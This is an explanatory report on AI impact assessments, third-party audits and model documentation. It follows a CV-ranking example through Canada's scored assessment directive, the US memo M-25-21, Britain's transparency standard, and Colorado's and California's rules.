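# AI impact assessments, third-party audits and model documentation: what is required, who complies, and why the rules differ

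## Impact assessments, audits and model documentation: what each one is

Impact assessments, audits and model documentation are the main ways governments, companies and outside researchers check artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system could harm, how, and what will be done about it. The organisation that plans to use the system usually writes it. An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Model documentation is the information a model's maker provides about how it built and tested the model. Assurance is the umbrella term for these and other activities, such as testing and certification, that give other people justified confidence in a system.

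Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants. The model is the trained component, which in this case turns the text of a CV into a score. The system is the product around it, including the form where applicants upload their CVs, the chain's own data and the screen where a recruiter sees the ranked list. The software company is the developer (the "provider" in EU law). The chain is the deployer, because it uses the system on other people.

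Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) advises this kind of buyer in *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), which goes through a purchase step by step with short illustrative cases. The advice is not binding, but the government still referred to it in a parliamentary answer in March 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Recruitment* (2026).

### Impact assessments

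The chain writes the impact assessment. If it follows DSIT's guidance, it writes one before buying, about the kind of system it plans to buy, and another between purchase and launch, about the system it bought. The document would set out what the chain wants the ranking for, who applies to it for work, and how the ranking could treat some of them badly. One likely entry, from DSIT's list of risks, is that a sifting tool may count employment gaps against applicants, which falls hardest on parents, carers, and people with disabilities or long-term illnesses. The chain would write a remedy next to that risk, perhaps that a recruiter reads every CV with a gap.

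Part of the work is consulting the people affected. In one of DSIT's cases, an employer that wants a tool for writing job adverts consults potential applicants and learns that the wording may discourage some of them from applying. It then has a trained employee review every advert before it is published.

The chain's managers are the first to read the impact assessment, because they have to decide whether to go ahead. A regulator may read it next. DSIT says that an AI system that involves personal data also needs a data protection impact assessment, which is narrower and covers risks to that data. It adds that an employer that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection regulator.

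The form comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act obliges federal agencies to study what a proposed action would do to the human environment and to set out the result in an environmental impact statement. Privacy law borrowed the idea, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made assessments compulsory for risky uses of personal data. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, carried it over to automated decisions by public agencies. Under their proposal an agency would do four things before committing itself to a system:

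- publish its definition of "automated decision system";
- disclose the system and its purpose;
- assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects;
- plan how outside researchers could examine it once it was running.

The public would then comment. Anyone who found the assessment inadequate could challenge it before an oversight body or in court, and the agency would repeat the assessment on a schedule, for instance every two years. The proposal stood out because the assessments would be public. As Reisman and colleagues pointed out, organisations do not share their GDPR assessments with the public, and outside researchers have no built-in role in them.

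An impact assessment is a prediction, normally written by the party that wants the system. Reisman and colleagues saw a danger that agencies would treat it as a checkbox to "mark off and forget", so they wanted the right of challenge. They say that environmental impact statements, the precedent for these assessments, have made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and better at informing the public, but have by no means solved the problem of environmental damage. Even an honest assessment by the supermarket chain cannot show how the system ranks the chain's applicants, because the chain first writes it before the system has ranked any.

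### Audits

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) give a general definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria may come from a statute, a published standard or a company's own policies.

An audit's result depends heavily on its criteria. Suppose an auditor finds that a ranking system shortlists 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The system fails if the criterion is a ratio of at least 0.8, but the developer passes if the criterion is only that it must calculate and publish the ratio.

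One of DSIT's cases is close to the running example. An employer considering a system that scores applicants on their CVs and cover letters asks the supplier for evidence of a bias audit. The audit compares the system's performance by sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and the results suggest that disabled or neurodivergent applicants may be disadvantaged. The employer still buys the system, but sends applicants who declare a disability to a manual review, tells all applicants about this route, and has the supplier repeat the audit every six months. This is a reasonable use of an audit, though the arrangement doesn't help applicants who would rather not declare a disability.

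Auditors can examine a system before launch, during a redesign or after it has gone live. People who cannot repeat the work themselves rely on the result, including buyers, regulators and sometimes the public. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written partly from experience of auditing hiring tools, sets conditions for an audit that outsiders can trust. The audit must use public criteria to test whether the system complies with a particular law or standard. The auditors must be professionally qualified, and part of the result must be made public. Many so-called audits would not meet these conditions, and laws use the word "audit" in conflicting ways.

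Some of the confusion arises because AI auditing developed from two different practices. One is financial auditing, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sketches its history. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act led American companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required closer attention to financial reporting and fraud.

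The other origin of AI audits is discrimination testing, in which investigators send two applicants who differ only in race or sex to the same landlord or employer and compare how they are treated. Unlike a financial auditor, who has access to the company's books, a discrimination tester works without permission and sees only the inputs and outputs. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru took this outside approach in the best-known early audit of AI. They tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, and found almost no errors for lighter-skinned men but error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

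An audit covers only what its criteria include. The ranking system might treat men and women alike and still be useless at finding good shop staff. The findings also apply only to the version that the auditor tested. In another of DSIT's cases, a supplier updates a tool that reviews job descriptions, repeats its bias audit, discovers that fewer women are applying, and withdraws the update. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that AI audits rarely lead to an organisation being accountable, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and learn little about the organisation behind it.

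### Model cards and datasheets

Developers are responsible for model documentation. Its best-known form is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the format. The card was meant to be a one- or two-page document released with the model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its intended readers ranged from other developers to policymakers and the people a model affects.

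For the ranking model, the card might give "sorting English-language CVs for shop-floor vacancies" as the intended use and rule out rejecting anyone without human review. It would mainly report error rates, broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. Because it hired both women and Black people, the judges concluded that it could not be discriminating against Black women. A card that reported error rates only by sex and by race separately could similarly hide high error rates for Black women.

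"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards. One, for a program that detects smiles, shows that it wrongly detects them on older men far more often than on other people. The other compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated such terms more evenly, so a card soon becomes inaccurate if it isn't updated along with the model.

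*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) did the same for the data a model learns from. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet answers questions about a dataset, from why someone created it to who will maintain it, and the questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. For the ranking system, the important answers would be whose CVs the developer used, whether those people had agreed, and what counted as a good candidate. If a good candidate meant someone an employer had hired, the model will have learned that employer's old preferences. The paper mentions a precedent, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it amplified gender bias.

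The original model card format no longer suits general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost anything. *EvalCards* (2025) criticises the template for having no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments. When AI companies release a new model, they now commonly publish a system card, which is a longer report on the model's tests and safeguards.

Model cards and datasheets are only disclosures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubt that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also accept that a developer with proprietary training data might give only basic details about it. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

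### Who does the checking, and what they check

Auditors classify checks by the checker's relation to the organisation being examined. The software company does a first-party check when it tests its own ranking system, and the supermarket chain does a second-party check when it tests that system as a customer. A third-party check is done by an outsider with no stake in the result. The current edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) keeps this division and classes certification and regulatory audits as third-party.

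Sources differ on how to classify an outside auditor whom the software company hires and pays. ISO's 2018 text counts independent auditing organisations as third parties. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) treat any assurance provider that has a contract with the client as a second party, though they acknowledge that the line is often blurred in practice.

Independent auditors tend to have less access than internal ones. Raji and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, argue that a company's own auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, while outsiders often see only a model's outputs. But internal auditors answer to the employer whose product they are judging.

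What is checked matters as much as who checks it. Someone checking only a hiring model might run a thousand test CVs through it and study the scores. Checking the whole system also requires watching how recruiters use those scores, because a tiny difference can lead to a rejection if they open only the top twenty CVs. Reisman and colleagues make the same point about risk scores in criminal courts, where the mathematics matters less than one might think until one knows how judges use the scores.

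An audit can also check the organisation, including who can stop a launch, what happens to complaints and whether anyone repeats the tests. Kim and colleagues check both the organisation and the system. They interview everyone from managers to affected people, then inspect the data and models. They have tried this on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes examining whole companies in this way, in particular the safety and security practices of frontier developers. These companies train the general models that need the most computation, and each law sets its own threshold for how much.

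Certification is formal confirmation that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. Accreditation is formal confirmation that the certifier is competent. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements. Either the maker or an approved outside body carries it out, depending on the product. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires it for high-risk systems, which are those in regulated products or in listed sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants.

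### How the tools depend on each other

The supermarket chain cannot write a serious assessment by itself, because only the developer knows whose CVs trained the model and how often the model errs for applicants over fifty. DSIT therefore tells buyers to ask suppliers for their model cards, risk assessments and impact assessments, and to check them for risks that the buyer's own assessment missed.

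Vendors may refuse to disclose information, citing trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues thought some of these claims legitimate, but not those that would hide a system's existence, its purpose or the results of an agency's own assessment. They advised agencies to settle this before signing, with a contract in which the vendor gives up secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. An agency has much less bargaining power after it signs.

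An outside auditor without documentation is in a similar position. They can establish that the ranking system shortlists fewer women, but may never learn why. Raji and colleagues see internal audits as part of the answer, because they leave records that outside auditors can use later. The auditor's work also gives readers some reason to believe the model card. A good impact assessment helps the auditor choose which groups to test, because it identifies the applicants most at risk.

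The developer also lacks some of the facts. In one of DSIT's cases, an employer pilots an algorithm that ranks candidates' qualifications, and its performance is 20% below what the supplier demonstrated during the sale. The supplier suspects the way the employer labels its data, they change the categories together, and performance improves. The supplier's earlier tests could not have caught the problem because it lay in data that only the employer had.

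## Canada's scored impact assessment for government systems

A Canadian federal department that bought the supermarket's CV-ranking software would have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish it before using the system. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required this for new systems of this kind since April 2020. The directive comes from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. Its civil service arm, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintains the assessment, a questionnaire with points for each answer. The total places the system at one of four levels, which determines the safeguards the department must provide. Neither the EU AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights nor ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance on AI impact assessments, has such a score.

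The directive binds only the federal government. Canada has no general AI law because its most ambitious attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election (Chambers, *Doing Business In*, 2026).

### Which systems need an assessment

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers the defence department but not the armed forces or the tax agency.

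A system needs an assessment if it makes, or helps an official make, a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, whether or not it uses AI. A tool that sorts applications by complexity using machine-generated criteria is covered, but one that sorts them by the applicant's age or province under a rule written in legislation is not, because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement. The guide lists CV-screening tools among the covered systems, even when an official makes the final decision. Pilots are covered once their results affect real people.

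Systems that departments built or bought before April 2020 are exempt until someone changes them significantly. National security systems are also exempt, though the guide urges departments to follow as much of the directive as secrecy allows.

### From answers to a level

The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the second version on the government's open data portal in English and French. After that, it must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

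The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Nearly two-thirds of the points come from the 16 questions on data (55 points) and the 20 on impact (52). The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, as well as how long effects last and whether they are reversible. The other points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

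Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards. Four are about consultation, and the rest are about data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to contest a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its risk score; otherwise, it deducts nothing.

Suppose the CV-ranking system scores 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department's safeguards earn 62 of the 77 points, just over the threshold, the department deducts 13.5 points from the risk score. That lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II.

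The main duties at each level come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and, for peer review, from the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Machine or human | None | None |
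| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Machine or human | Documentation only | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Human | Courses | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Human | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

For the department in the example, the drop to Level II removes the rule that a person must make the final decision, so under the directive the software could reject applicants by itself. The head of the department no longer has to approve the system, and staff no longer have to take a course on it. The requirement for peer review by at least one expert stays the same. The department also still seems to have to explain refusals. The peer review guide, which applies from Level II upwards, describes departments as obliged to give people who are denied a service or benefit a meaningful explanation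 and a way to challenge the decision. At Level I, a general published explanation of common results is enough.

The Treasury Board amended the directive again in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing among the changes. The rule on human decisions remains. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper from November, describes it as applying to the two highest levels.

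It is odd that the 15% deduction can let a department with good privacy controls, consultation and record-keeping avoid the requirement for a human decision, since none of those things replaces one. Departments get the full deduction at 62 points for safeguards and nothing below that. The deduction does give departments a reason to plan safeguards early, and few projects can use it to avoid the human decision, because only a Level III system with a raw score below about 100 can drop to Level II this way.

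### Who checks the answers

The senior official in charge of the programme that will use the system is also responsible for the assessment. Officials who run the scheme told Kaye (2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*) that the Secretariat offers help but departments don't have to take it. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality but thought they had improved. IT departments wrote many of the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff alone may be ill-equipped to judge effects on people's rights.

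Self-scoring is weaker still because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions on safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns nothing, but for questions on risk it means that ignorance lowers the score. The system with 90 points is less than six points above the boundary with Level II, and an average data question carries more than three points. If the department knew too little about the software's data to answer two such questions, the system could fall to Level II even without credit for safeguards. A buyer of commercial software could easily be in that position. Requiring the highest score for an unknown answer would instead give departments a reason to find out.

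Peer review should catch some of this. The guide tells reviewers to first validate the department's answers and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that affects the assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. A reviewer who followed this advice could get a real answer to a question the department had marked "unknown", or correct an answer that was too generous.

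The department chooses the peer reviewer and supplies the documents used to check its answers. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. It lists payment as a possible conflict of interest but permits paid reviewers if the department manages the conflict. The department can publish a summary instead of the full review. Level I systems need no peer review, so if a department's answers wrongly place a system at that level, no peer reviewer has to check them.

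One published Level I case is a model that identifies old employment insurance claims that recalculation would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the model a risk score of 30, so the department does not have to arrange peer review, notify claimants or have a person make the decision. That may well be the right result for this model, but the public can judge it only by the department's own scoring.

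The immigration department's system for visitor visa applications from abroad is more contentious. The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer then screens those applicants for admissibility, and only officers can refuse anyone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the system's assessment and peer review with applicants' posts on Reddit.

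The department placed the system at Level II but rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software cannot refuse an application. That reasoning is sound for refusals, but it doesn't settle what happens to people whose applications the software sorts into a more complex tier. The assessment has little detail on what defines a tier or how it affects the outcome. It mentions bias tests and other safeguards, but much of the supporting material is not public. On Reddit, applicants guessed at why officers had refused them and described delays that disrupted jobs and family visits. These posts are not a representative sample and cannot show that the software caused any delay, but they describe harm from waiting, which the assessment barely covers.

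The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carried out the peer review. It praised the department's choice of a decision tree, a type of model whose steps people can follow, but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The review was useful, but Das and colleagues found that it dealt mainly with modelling rather than how officers make decisions.

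The form itself is part of the difficulty. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) similarly criticized the completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, which consisted largely of yes-or-no answers and said little about why the tool might do harm. The June 2025 revision added more detailed questions and more room for explanation.

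### What departments have published

The government's register listed 18 assessments in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Kaye counted 22 that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department, but did not break them down by level. Later assessments cover facial recognition in the passport programme (Open Government Portal, August 2025) and an assistant for staff who handle federal employees' pay (Government of Canada, *GC HR and Pay*, 2026). The Secretariat has also published one of its own, for a pilot of the hiring tool Knockri.

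It is hard to say how many assessments are missing. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, which covers over 400 systems in 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 39%, or about 160 systems, were already in production. Dividing the number of assessments by 160 would not give a compliance rate, because most of the systems are internal tools, many of which make no decisions about people, and the directive also covers rule-based software that is not AI. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that the assessments are meant to be on the open data portal "(and some are)", and suggests linking each register entry to its assessment, which would show where assessments are missing.

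The directive sets no fines for departments that break it, but the Treasury Board can take whatever measures it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. People can challenge a decision about themselves, but they have no right to challenge the assessment, although Reisman and colleagues had wanted them to have one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records that participants in a consultation before the 2023 revision asked for stronger oversight and for assessments that were better and easier to find.

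Publishing the assessments has still been of some use. The immigration lawyer William Tao told Kaye that they were his main public source on the systems that handle his clients' cases. The department also published an analysis of effects by gender and age with one assessment, for a youth work permit programme. Lawyers learned from this that travel history and country of origin influence how the software categorises applicants.

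### The United States: one category and a deadline

The US government classifies each use of AI as "high-impact" or not, rather than assigning it a level. The rules are in Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies.

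A use is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, job, housing, credit or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis. An official who disagrees has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

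Before launching a high-impact use, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers:

- its purpose and expected benefit;
- the quality of the data;
- possible effects on privacy and civil rights;
- its costs;
- a schedule for reassessment.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must document the assessment but, unlike Canada's rules, the memo does not require the agency to publish it. The public sees an annual inventory of AI uses instead.

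The memo's sanction is stronger than anything in Canada's directive. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the practices in place, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Canada's directive does not exempt pilots that affect real people. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

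After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* surveyed 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had withdrawn or retired four others. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and match their faces against a database.

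FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies can also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a system. The same department moved two Microsoft Copilot products out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone. But agencies classify their own systems, just as Canadian departments answer the questionnaire about theirs, and in the US a single judgement removes every requirement.

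### Britain: a published record

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for telling the public what an algorithmic tool is, how and why a government body uses it, and how it affects decisions. The standard produces no score and does not determine which safeguards apply, so it is closer to documentation than to an impact assessment. It began in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme. In February 2024 the government announced that it would make the standard mandatory, and the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) later defined which bodies and tools it covers.

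The requirement greatly increased the number of records. There were 59 in May 2025, and the UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported that 53 of them had appeared in the previous twelve months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a later but undated count, found 136 records from 73 public bodies.

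The mandate is government policy, not law, as the minister Murray explained in *Government Departments* (2026), a parliamentary answer. The government enforces it through spending controls. A team that requests a budget for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the money. This gives the standard some force, but less over tools that need no new funding.

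By the end of 2025 the government had also met a promise to publish a record for every in-scope tool that its main departments had identified by March of that year. The promise did not cover their associated public bodies or tools that no one had identified. Murray told parliament that no single reporting system counts all the AI tools used across government, so the share covered by the 125 records is unknown.

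## Colorado's repealed impact assessment and what companies do voluntarily

Canada's directive, the US memo and Britain's transparency standard apply only to government bodies. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required private companies to write impact assessments too. It repealed the law in May 2026, before any company had to comply, and the replacement doesn't require impact assessments.

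### What the 2024 act would have required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an AI system unlawfully treats or affects people differently because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered high-risk systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The supermarket's CV-ranking software would have counted as high-risk because recruiters use its scores to decide whom to hire.

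A chain using the software in Colorado would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. "Reasonable care" is a loose standard, so the act would have let companies show they had met it by running a risk management programme, writing impact assessments and giving applicants the required notices. A court would then have presumed reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

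The risk programme had to set out the principles, procedures and staff the chain would rely on to find, record and reduce risks of discrimination. Whether the programme was reasonable depended on the chain's size, its systems, its data and the guidance in recognised frameworks. The act named two such frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

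The chain or a contractor would have written an impact assessment at least once a year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification to the software. Each had to cover seven things, as far as the chain could reasonably know them:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits;
- known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them;
- the categories of data the system processes, and its outputs;
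- the categories of any data the chain used to customise it;
- the metrics used to evaluate its performance and known limitations;
- what the chain does to tell people about the system;
- monitoring after launch, and safeguards for users.

Unlike Canada's questionnaire, this assessment had no score and triggered no extra safeguards. The chain had to list its metrics but could choose them itself, and the act set no limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. Under a separate duty, closer to an audit, the chain had to review each high-risk system once a year to make sure it was not causing discrimination. If the chain discovered that a system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

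The attorney general could have demanded the assessments, but the public would not have seen them because they were exempt from the state's open records law. The chain's website would have given applicants only a summary of its high-risk systems, the data it collected and how it managed the risks.

### Why Colorado repealed it

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations", according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. In August 2025 he called a special legislative session, which postponed the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

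Most of the pressure came from industry and the federal government. Critics called the requirements unworkable and said they would stifle innovation and burden smaller companies most, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. President Trump argued that state laws of this kind threaten American competitiveness and force developers to take race and sex into account. His December 2025 executive order singled out the Colorado act and called for a task force to challenge state AI laws.

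In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act. It argued that parts of the act violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (Electronic Privacy Information Center, 2026). The Justice Department asked to join the case, the first time the federal government had done so in a suit against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the act on April 27. Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

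Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the repeal was probably a response to these events, but the lawsuit cannot be the whole explanation. Legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, and the replacement had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both acts.

The impact assessment requirement burdened small companies less than the complaint suggests. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff did not have to write an assessment if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any suitable assessment the developer had given them. Larger companies, even those with only 60 employees, did not get this exemption, but they could cover several comparable systems in one assessment or reuse one they had written under another law.

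The critics had a stronger case when they called the act hard to apply. A system was a substantial factor if it assisted a decision and was "capable of altering" the outcome, which could describe almost any AI tool a recruiter consults. The act also didn't explain when systems were "comparable". The attorney general could have clarified these points in rules, so repeal was not the only remedy.

### What replaced it

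Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the term "high-risk" and regulates automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings or other outputs for use in decisions about people. The act applies when an output materially influences a decision, and it covers decisions in mostly the same areas of life as before. It still covers the CV-ranking software, since ranking is one of its examples of material influence.

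| Duty | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 act (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | None |
| Documentation for deployers | Uses, limitations, training data, how the developer tested for performance and reduced discrimination, and what the deployer needs for its assessment | Uses, known limitations, categories of training data, instructions, and what the deployer needs for its notices |
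| Notice before the decision | Directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons, the system's role, and the types and sources of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

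The 2026 act requires developers to disclose only known limitations in their documentation, whereas the 2024 act also required them to disclose "reasonably foreseeable" ones. A developer that has never tested its software on applicants over fifty may therefore have no limitation to report for that group. Developers also no longer have to describe how they evaluated their systems.

A rejected applicant may also learn less. The chain must explain what part the ranking played, but the new act does not expressly require it to give the main reasons for the decision. The 2024 act already included human review, contrary to what Levi and Ghaemmaghami say, but the new act defines it better. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. Whether many applicants get such a review will depend on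 what "commercially reasonable" is taken to mean.

EPIC objected that the new act removes "many important safety and testing requirements", including the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. "Testing" overstates what the assessments involved, since the old act required no metrics. But these provisions made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained, and under the 2026 act the chain can use the software for years without checking for it.

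Discrimination is still illegal in Colorado. In discrimination cases under state law, the new act divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and it voids most contract terms that would make one cover the other's liability. This gives both some reason to test their software for discrimination. But a rejected applicant who wants to sue needs evidence that the software disadvantages a group, and a company that has never tested for this will have little to hand over.

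Only the attorney general can enforce the duties the new act creates. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami, though until 2030 a company usually first gets 60 days to correct the violation. The legislature expected the extra work to take two-fifths of a full-time post and provided $46,190 for the first year. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms are exempt in their insurance business. Many health care organisations are also exempt, except when they make employment decisions.

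The attorney general must also adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists August 11 for the first draft and October 26 for the public hearing. The August draft set detailed standards for material influence, explanations and human review, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog.

A revised draft of October 6 kept the January start. The attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and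 banking groups also complained about the timetable. EPIC and two other advocacy groups worried instead that the draft would let deployers evade responsibility.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might also delay the new act's start date, while EPIC thought the repeal might have left xAI with little or nothing to sue over. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1 as the deadline.

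### California's risk assessments

California's privacy law requires private companies to assess some automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations require a business to write a risk assessment before it starts any activity that the regulations treat as a significant risk to privacy. These activities include selling personal information, processing sensitive information, using automated technology for a significant decision about someone, and training such technology on personal information.

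California's assessment covers the purpose of the processing, the information involved, the benefits, the possible harms to consumers and the safeguards. For an automated decision, the business must also describe the system's logic and how it will use the output. The business then records whether it will go ahead. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, so the assessment is meant to inform the decision whether to use the system.

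The duty began on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way. They must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. By April 1, 2028, they must file information with the agency about their 2026 and 2027 assessments, including how many they did and what kinds of personal information these covered. An executive must attest to the filing. Businesses don't have to file the assessments themselves, but must hand them over within 30 days if the agency or the state's attorney general asks.

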